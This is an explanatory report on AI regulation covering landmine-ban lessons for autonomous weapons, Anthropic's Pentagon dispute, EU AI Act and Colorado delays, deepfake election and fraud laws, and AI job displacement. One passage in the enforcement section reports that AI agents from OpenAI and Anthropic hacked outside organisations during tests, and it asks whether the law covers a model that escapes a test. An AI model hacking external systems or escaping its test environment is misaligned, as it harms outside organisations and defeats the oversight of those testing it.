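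The landmine ban met more resistance. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to prohibit them. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and requires them to clear mined land.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, a yearly report from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The world's stockpile fell from an estimated 160 million in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. Russia, which never joined the treaty, holds an estimated 26 million of the remaining mines. The United States, China and India also stayed out.

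Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. They then rose, and the Monitor counted 6,279 in 2024, nearly half of them in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. Early counts missed many victims, so the original fall was probably larger than recorded. But the end of several wars also reduced casualties, and new wars and armed groups' homemade mines caused much of the later rise, so these figures do not isolate the treaty's effect. The evidence is strongest on stockpiles, where members had to report what they destroyed.

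Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since withdrawn from the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from governments that fear invasion, and it would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update may be enough to turn a drone that waits for a pilot's decision into one that acts without it.

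### A supplier's terms in place of a law

Without a binding rule, limits on military AI may depend on the companies that sell it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work.

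The government made the designations under two statutes, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither requires a court to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

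A contract binds only its signatories, and the Pentagon has other suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published terms bar the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Much of that protection depends on Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each strike and can be changed by the Pentagon. OpenAI has also argued that supplying its models only through the cloud keeps them off the weapons. But the guidance software on Ukraine's attack drones runs on small onboard computers and does not need a large language model, so strict terms from every company that makes such models would not restrict it.

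## General AI laws postponed or rewritten before they took effect

The European Union and the US state of Colorado both passed broad AI laws in 2024. As of early December 2026, the parts of those laws that deal most directly with unfair automated decisions are not in force. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

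A legal database may list a law as "in force" before most of its duties begin. An EU regulation "enters into force" when it becomes part of EU law, but people have to obey each rule only from the date it "applies". The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its general date of application was two years later. Article 113 of the Act sets out the dates. To learn whether a rule binds anyone today, a reader also has to check for later amendments, exemptions for products already on sale, and an authority with the power to enforce it.

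### How the EU AI Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, allows high-risk ones under strict conditions, requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots, and places no specific requirements on the rest. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and power products such as ChatGPT.

The original bans have applied since February 2, 2025. They cover:

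- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from people's bodies or faces
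- scraping photographs indiscriminately to build face databases, and most live face matching by police in public places

A system can count as high-risk because it is used in an area such as hiring, credit, education, welfare or policing, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. An employer or bank that uses the system must assign trained staff to oversee it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to look for bias before the sale, whether or not any applicant had complained.

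### What the digital omnibus postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, delayed these high-risk duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start.

| Rule | Original date | Present date | Applies in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
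| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on nudify tools | None | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk systems, by use | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | No |
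| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | No |

The new dates also widen an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so one sale before that date also exempts later copies. If a company first sells a hiring program in November 2027, it can sell the same version to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The original Act had a similar exemption with an earlier cut-off, and the delay extends it to another 16 months of new products.

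Software companies update their products often, so how many older high-risk systems the EU AI Act covers depends largely on which updates regulators treat as significant. The Act's bans apply to old and new systems alike, and high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody has changed them.

The omnibus loosened some other duties. Employers had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. The omnibus also made the law stricter in other respects, giving the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, detailed powers to inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

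### Who enforces the Act, and what they have done

Enforcement of the bans, the disclosure rules and the duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The bans had already applied for 18 months. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, which would include a hiring or credit program from a specialist supplier.

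Many member states missed the August 2, 2025 deadline for naming those national authorities. By June 17, 2026, nine countries had named both required authorities, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none, according to the monitoring site artificialintelligenceact.eu. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor, although the new rules had begun to apply there. The Commission can take late governments to court, but that does not help people who want to complain now.

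*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

On September 1 the Commission said it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). By October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act, which generally exempts research and testing before release, covers a model that escapes from a test. None of this activity has much to do with unfair decisions about jobs or loans.

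No fine under the Act had become public by early December 2026. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, it is €15 million or 3%. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. France's regulator issued the first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google, eight months after that law began to apply in May 2018.

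### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 act was narrower than the EU's and focused on discrimination. It covered AI that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination caused by these systems. Users also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal to a human where feasible.

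Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 while voicing reservations, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect.

The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to decisions made from then on. It drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but retains duties to inform people and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also provides for human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must also write rules on the disclosures by the start date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and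 Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

The change shifts much of the work of finding discrimination to the people affected. The 2024 act would have required a lender to check its software for discrimination every year. A lender could comply with the new act by telling applicants about the software, keeping records and offering human review, even if the software treated one group worse. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but someone would have to notice and prove the discrimination.

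The new date could be delayed too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged Colorado's regulation in federal court, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could hold up the replacement (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

### The federal effort to override state laws

Colorado acted while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI, which lawyers call pre-emption. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents answer that Congress has not set a national standard to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

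President Trump then turned to an executive order, issued on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It also led to the policy statement on state AI laws that the FTC proposed in July 2026. The order singled out Colorado's act, on the ground that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

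An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so the White House asked Congress to act in its 2026 framework. AI laws in Texas and Illinois took effect as planned on January 1, 2026, three weeks after the order.

Colorado's AI act is the law most likely to have been stopped by federal pressure, though the state's own legislature repealed it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's efforts and the EU's decision to delay its own rules among the concerns that led the state to form a committee on revising the act. But state legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace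 2024 law*, and they first postponed it four months before the executive order. Industry opposition and the governor's doubts might have led to the repeal even without federal pressure. The threat of lawsuits or lost funding may also have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but there is no way to count how many.

### The arguments for and against delay

The best argument for the EU's delay is the lack of technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not specify a figure or how to measure it. Detailed standards are meant to fill such gaps, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply.

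The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. If the duties had started in August 2026, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and some would have paid for compliance work twice. Small firms would have had the most trouble, since they can least afford specialist lawyers.

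The omnibus also cites compliance costs as a reason. Its preamble says that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made the burden "heavier than expected", and that the changes do not lower protection. The claim about protection is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because someone rejected by a biased program in early 2027 will lack safeguards they would have had under the original timetable, though data protection and discrimination law will still apply. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the effect on fundamental rights and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency.

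Critics can also object that the delay rewards governments and standards bodies for missing their deadlines. Companies that prepared on time spent money that their competitors saved. The EU also had a milder option, which it had already used for general-purpose models. Developers of those models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. The same arrangement for high-risk systems would have given companies time to learn without suspending their duties.

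Some opponents of the Act also dislike the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus mostly delayed the duties without fixing this problem. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if standards are still missing, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

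The case for delay is therefore strongest for duties that depend on technical measurements, and weaker for simpler duties that need no technical standard, such as telling workers that their employer uses a high-risk system.

### Judging laws that have not applied

Neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's duty of care had started by late 2026, so if biased hiring tools were as common then as in 2024, that would not be evidence against either. An improvement could not be attributed to either law just because it had been passed. A researcher who assumed that the high-risk duties started in August 2026 would compare two periods without them and probably conclude that they had no effect.

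Companies may still have changed their behaviour in advance. Some probably began testing their software when the deadlines looked firm, and a postponement gives them a reason to stop. Nobody has published the repeated measurements that would show either effect. Researchers could use the delay to test now how hiring and credit tools treat different groups, and repeat the tests after December 2027.

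Researchers could study Colorado's law earlier, by comparing the state with similar ones from January. They would need to check whether suppliers had changed their software nationwide to comply with it, because applicants in other states would then benefit too and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

The EU's original bans did take effect, in February 2025. But no one counted the banned systems beforehand, and some of the practices, such as social scoring, may have been rare in Europe anyway. The absence of fines could equally mean that most companies are complying or that no one is checking.

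## Deepfakes in elections and fraud: bans, labels and court rulings

Many laws on deceptive deepfakes have taken effect, unlike the EU's high-risk duties, but US judges have blocked several of the election laws on free speech grounds. South Korea has applied a stricter ban in three elections, and its election commission now finds far more illegal deepfakes than it did in the first.

Lawmakers have tried three approaches to deepfakes. Some laws ban publishing certain deepfakes during a set period before an election. Others allow them but require a notice that software created or altered the content. The third approach relies on general laws against fraud and impersonation. Bans and labelling rules can apply during a campaign, before anyone has proved harm, but they can also restrict satire. Fraud cases usually require proof that a lie caused a loss, and a court may not reach a verdict until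 long after the election.

### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on September 17 signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

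The first law, AB 2839, prohibited altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer, and anyone who received prohibited media could sue. The second, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

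Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects even many deliberate lies. The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, because AB 2839 restricted speech based on its subject and punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing those that helped one. Under this test, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

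Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest but found that California had narrower options. The state could have prohibited only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allowed only candidates harmed by a fake to sue. He also rejected the disclaimer requirement, because in many videos the required text would have filled the screen, and wrote that a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke". He found the law too vague as well. When he asked the state's lawyer whether it covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

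The two sides disagreed most about whether corrections could replace a ban. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, as an existing solution. Neither argument establishes whether corrections reach people before they vote, but California had the burden of proof. Its case would probably be strongest for a fake released the night before an election.

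AB 2655 failed for a different reason. In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides the state's removal duty. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. The court did not rule on the free speech claims. California has appealed. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), says eleven outside groups or individuals have filed briefs supporting the challenge.

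Both orders protect only the people and companies that sued. California could in theory enforce AB 2839 against someone else, who could then raise the same objections.

### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's election deepfake law has survived so far, but no court has ruled it constitutional. In 2023 the state made it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake within 90 days of an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A later amendment added other periods. A candidate who breaks the law can lose the office they won.

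Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for it and had shared the Harris video without a label. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the appeals court's ruling that Kohls lacked standing, the right to sue that comes from facing a real injury, because a video labelled as parody is not realistic enough to count as a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing, but the court refused to block the law while the case continues because she had waited 16 months to sue.

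X has separately challenged the Minnesota law. According to FindLaw, a judge found that the company had shown no injury, and X then amended its complaint. The state's attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss that version as well, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

In January 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law, ruling for the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. The law covered anyone who spread deceptive media in "reckless disregard" of the risk of changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, considered it an overly broad response to political deepfakes (*Regulating Political Deepfakes*, 2026).

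Montana's law shows that lighter rules can face the same objection. Its sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said that it "just requires disclosure" (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). In 2026 a political group mailed voters doctored pictures that showed candidates holding pride flags. The candidates complained, but the state's commissioner of political practices dismissed the complaints on August 20 because the mailers were outlandish enough to count as satire. On September 16, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the law (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

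Under the rulings, US states could still pass a narrower law, such as a ban on fakes that give a false polling date. But much of what alarmed legislators, including the Harris video, would still be legal.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

In the 90 days before a vote, South Korea bans campaigning with realistic AI-made images, audio and video, even if they are labeled. Before that period, campaigners may use them if they label them. The law took effect in January 2024, and people who break the ban can be imprisoned for up to seven years. The National Election Commission looks for violations and asks platforms to delete them.

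South Korea's election commission found 129 illegal deepfakes in the first 19 days, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). It had made 388 deletion requests by the end of the April 2024 general election and made 10,510, about 27 times as many, in the presidential election of June 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Shortly before the local elections of June 3, 2026, the running total was 8,832 (Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*), and it was expected to pass the presidential figure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

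The figures show that the threat of prison didn't stop people from making deepfakes, but the increase doesn't prove that the ban failed. AI tools became cheaper and better, the commission may have searched harder, and presidential elections attract more attention than others.

Few of these cases go beyond deletion. Alongside the 8,832 requests in 2026, Daum listed two criminal complaints, one request for an investigation and 32 warnings, which together equal about 0.4% of that number. By the eve of the 2024 vote, the commission had issued one warning and two compliance requests over deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*. Deepfakes then accounted for only about 0.5% of its requests to delete illegal election posts.

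Reports differ on when serious enforcement began. The commission filed a criminal complaint over deepfakes in May 2025, according to OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025). But MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) described fines of 5 million won ($3,400) each for two people that December as the first enforcement. Daum called a complaint of February 9, 2026, against a candidate who withdrew two weeks later, the first police report. That complaint could not have been based on the ban, because the 90-day period did not begin until March 5.

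A request also doesn't guarantee removal, although most illegal posts seem to be removed eventually. The commission detected 251,379 illegal election posts of all kinds during four elections from 2022 to 2025, and about 10,000, or 4%, were still online when a legislator obtained the data (Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong*). For a campaign, the speed of removal matters more than the share of posts eventually removed, because a fake deleted after the vote has already had its effect.

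South Korea therefore has a binding rule that authorities enforce and platforms seem largely to follow. But it has no measure of how much the ban changed the number of voters who saw or believed deepfakes. The ban also covers labelled satire that US courts would protect, a drawback the counts don't include.

### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed someone else's phone number. Steve Kramer, a political consultant then working for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted to arranging the calls and described them as a warning about AI, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Phillips denied knowing about the scheme.

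Authorities had to rely mostly on older laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator for telephone and broadcasting companies, ruled in February 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal, but Kramer's calls had gone out the month before. In May the FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine for disguising the number, and it finalized the fine in September. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the case rested on the Truth in Caller ID Act, not the law about robocalls. Disguising the number would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had voiced the calls.

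Kramer told the Associated Press in June 2025 that he would not pay. The FCC cannot collect such a fine itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue him for it.

The telephone company, Lingo Telecom, did settle. It had given the calls the highest level of caller ID attestation, in effect vouching that the caller had the right to use the number, which made other phone companies less likely to spot the deception (Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC*, 2024). The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully (CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine*). The settlement may matter more than Kramer's larger fine, because Lingo carries calls for many customers and needs the regulator's permission to stay in business.

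New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges before it. Kramer had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. Biden's name was not on the ballot, though he won through write-in votes. Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, so it is unclear which argument persuaded them. Both arguments depend on the unusual status of that primary, so they would be little help to someone who faked a call before an ordinary election.

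The investigation was unusually easy because phone companies keep records and Kramer confessed. Even so, 17 months after the calls, nobody had gone to prison and Kramer was refusing to pay his fine.

### Labels and how files lose them

There are three main ways to label AI-made media. A visible label is text or a logo on the picture. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the name of the program that made it. A watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that people can't notice but software can detect.

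Many large companies use a metadata standard called C2PA, or Content Credentials. The program that makes an image writes a record of its origin and signs it with a cryptographic key. The signature shows whether someone has altered the record but cannot stop anyone from deleting it. When a user uploads the image, the platform usually compresses it into a new file and may not copy the record across. A screenshot also loses the record, because it saves only what is on the screen. Watermarks can survive both, but heavy editing may destroy them, and a detector generally recognises only the watermarks it was built for. Cropping removes many visible labels.

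Journalists have tested how often labels reach the viewer. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had together labelled about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. The companies had promised to label AI content, but no general US or EU law required it at the time, so these tests show how well voluntary labelling works.

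China made labelling of AI-generated media compulsory on September 1, 2025. Companies that generate the media must add both a visible label and metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and mark a post as AI-made if they find it, as possibly AI-made if only the user says the post is AI-made, and as suspected AI-made if their own software detects signs of AI. Users can still ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record.

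In February 2026 China's internet regulator said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Those figures show active enforcement, but not what share of AI content carries a label. Measuring that share would require a random sample of posts, a reliable way to tell which ones AI had made, and a count of how many of those were labelled. The second step is the hardest because unlabelled fakes are also the most difficult to identify.

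Partial compliance can itself do harm. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without them. If the same applies to deepfakes, labelling 30% of them could make the rest more convincing. The EU's labelling duties began in August 2026, too recently to show whether a legal requirement does much better.

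### How much harm election deepfakes did

The best evidence suggests that deepfakes have rarely swung elections, including in places without a ban, although many officials feared before 2024 that they would. Britain had no law specific to election deepfakes when it voted in July 2024. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI, found 16 viral AI fakes during that campaign and 11 during the French and EU elections that year. They found no evidence that any of these changed a result.

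Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 uses of AI in elections held in 2024. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as campaigns using AI to translate speeches. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. That figure covers only what the fact-checkers reviewed, and Meta had an interest in a low number.

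In a later case that looked more dangerous, a fake television news report showed Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate in Ireland's October 2025 presidential election, withdrawing from the race. The fake appeared a few days before the election. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, so it could have lost her many votes without changing the result.

These studies are limited because researchers can count viral posts but not private messages, and can seldom tell from an election result why a few thousand people stayed at home. Deepfakes can also do damage without deciding an election, by humiliating a candidate or by letting politicians dismiss real recordings as fake. AI video has improved so much since 2024 that the findings may not hold for 2026. Still, they show that a state can't credit its deepfake law just because deepfakes caused little trouble in its election, since Britain had a similar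 experience without such a law.

### Losses to voice and video fraud

The evidence of harm is much stronger for fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million, or around 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. The AI total is an imprecise measure of deepfake fraud because it includes more than cloned voices and faces, while many victims never report a loss and some never learn that the voice on the phone was artificial. The consulting firm Deloitte forecasts fraud losses of $40 billion a year in the United States by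 2027, but its starting figure of $12.3 billion for 2023 is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime that year, so the forecast is not an estimate of deepfake fraud alone.

Catching offenders is a bigger problem than gaps in the law, because they often work from another country and move the money within hours. Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has let the agency seek refunds and penalties from anyone who impersonates a business or a government body. Americans reported losing about $2.7 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. The rule was in force for only nine months of 2024, and losses might have grown faster without it, but there is no sign yet that it has reduced them.

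## Job losses: laws that ask employers to report automation

No general US law stops an employer from replacing workers with AI. The best-known state measure is New York's. In March 2025, the state began asking employers on its mass layoff form whether automation contributed to the job cuts. Members of Congress have proposed similar reporting requirements. Chinese tribunals have gone further, ruling that replacing a worker with AI is not in itself a lawful ground for dismissal.

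### How many jobs AI has displaced

Studies published in 2026 have consistently found that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but their findings differ on whether AI is making it harder for young people to get a first job.

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how far a large language model could do their tasks.

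Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

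This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both kinds of occupation, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. If companies had been firing young staff to make room for AI, that rate should have risen.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the 19% as AI's effect. They also compared the most and least exposed occupations after allowing for other differences between them, using firms with records back to 2018:

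| Allowing for | Change in young workers' employment, most exposed against least exposed occupations | Distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | Yes |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | No |
| All three | −8.0 points | No |

Education makes the most difference, but it is hard to interpret. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt recent graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Employment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations also differed somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Other evidence points towards AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in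 occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative hiring records with a survey of companies' AI use. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year.

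But young people in France were also leaving permanent jobs less often. Contract endings fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, which offset some of the lost hiring. The Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between companies that used AI intensively and the rest. An Irish government report likewise found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*.

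Canadian studies give less support to the view that AI is causing job losses. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not AI could do much of the work. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A second Statistics Canada study, published in November 2026 and covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

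If young Canadians are struggling to find work that AI can't do, a weak job market is probably holding them back, and it could also be holding back some young Americans and French people in exposed occupations. But a weak job market would not easily explain why exposed occupations did so much worse in those two countries. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because companies' adoption is still modest and the period is short.

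Job displacement has better outcome data than most AI harms, but whether AI is causing it remains unsettled. The data also suggest that, if AI is responsible, much of the harm consists of jobs that employers never offered, which a law about layoffs would not cover.

### New York's layoff question

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. New York's version requires 90 days' notice and applies to private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. It covers layoffs that affect at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 people whatever their share (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). It also covers plant closures and some relocations.

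These thresholds exclude many job cuts. A company that laid off 60 of the 300 people in an office would not normally have to file, because 60 is only 20% of the staff. The same is true of a company that let 100 people leave over two years and replaced none of them.

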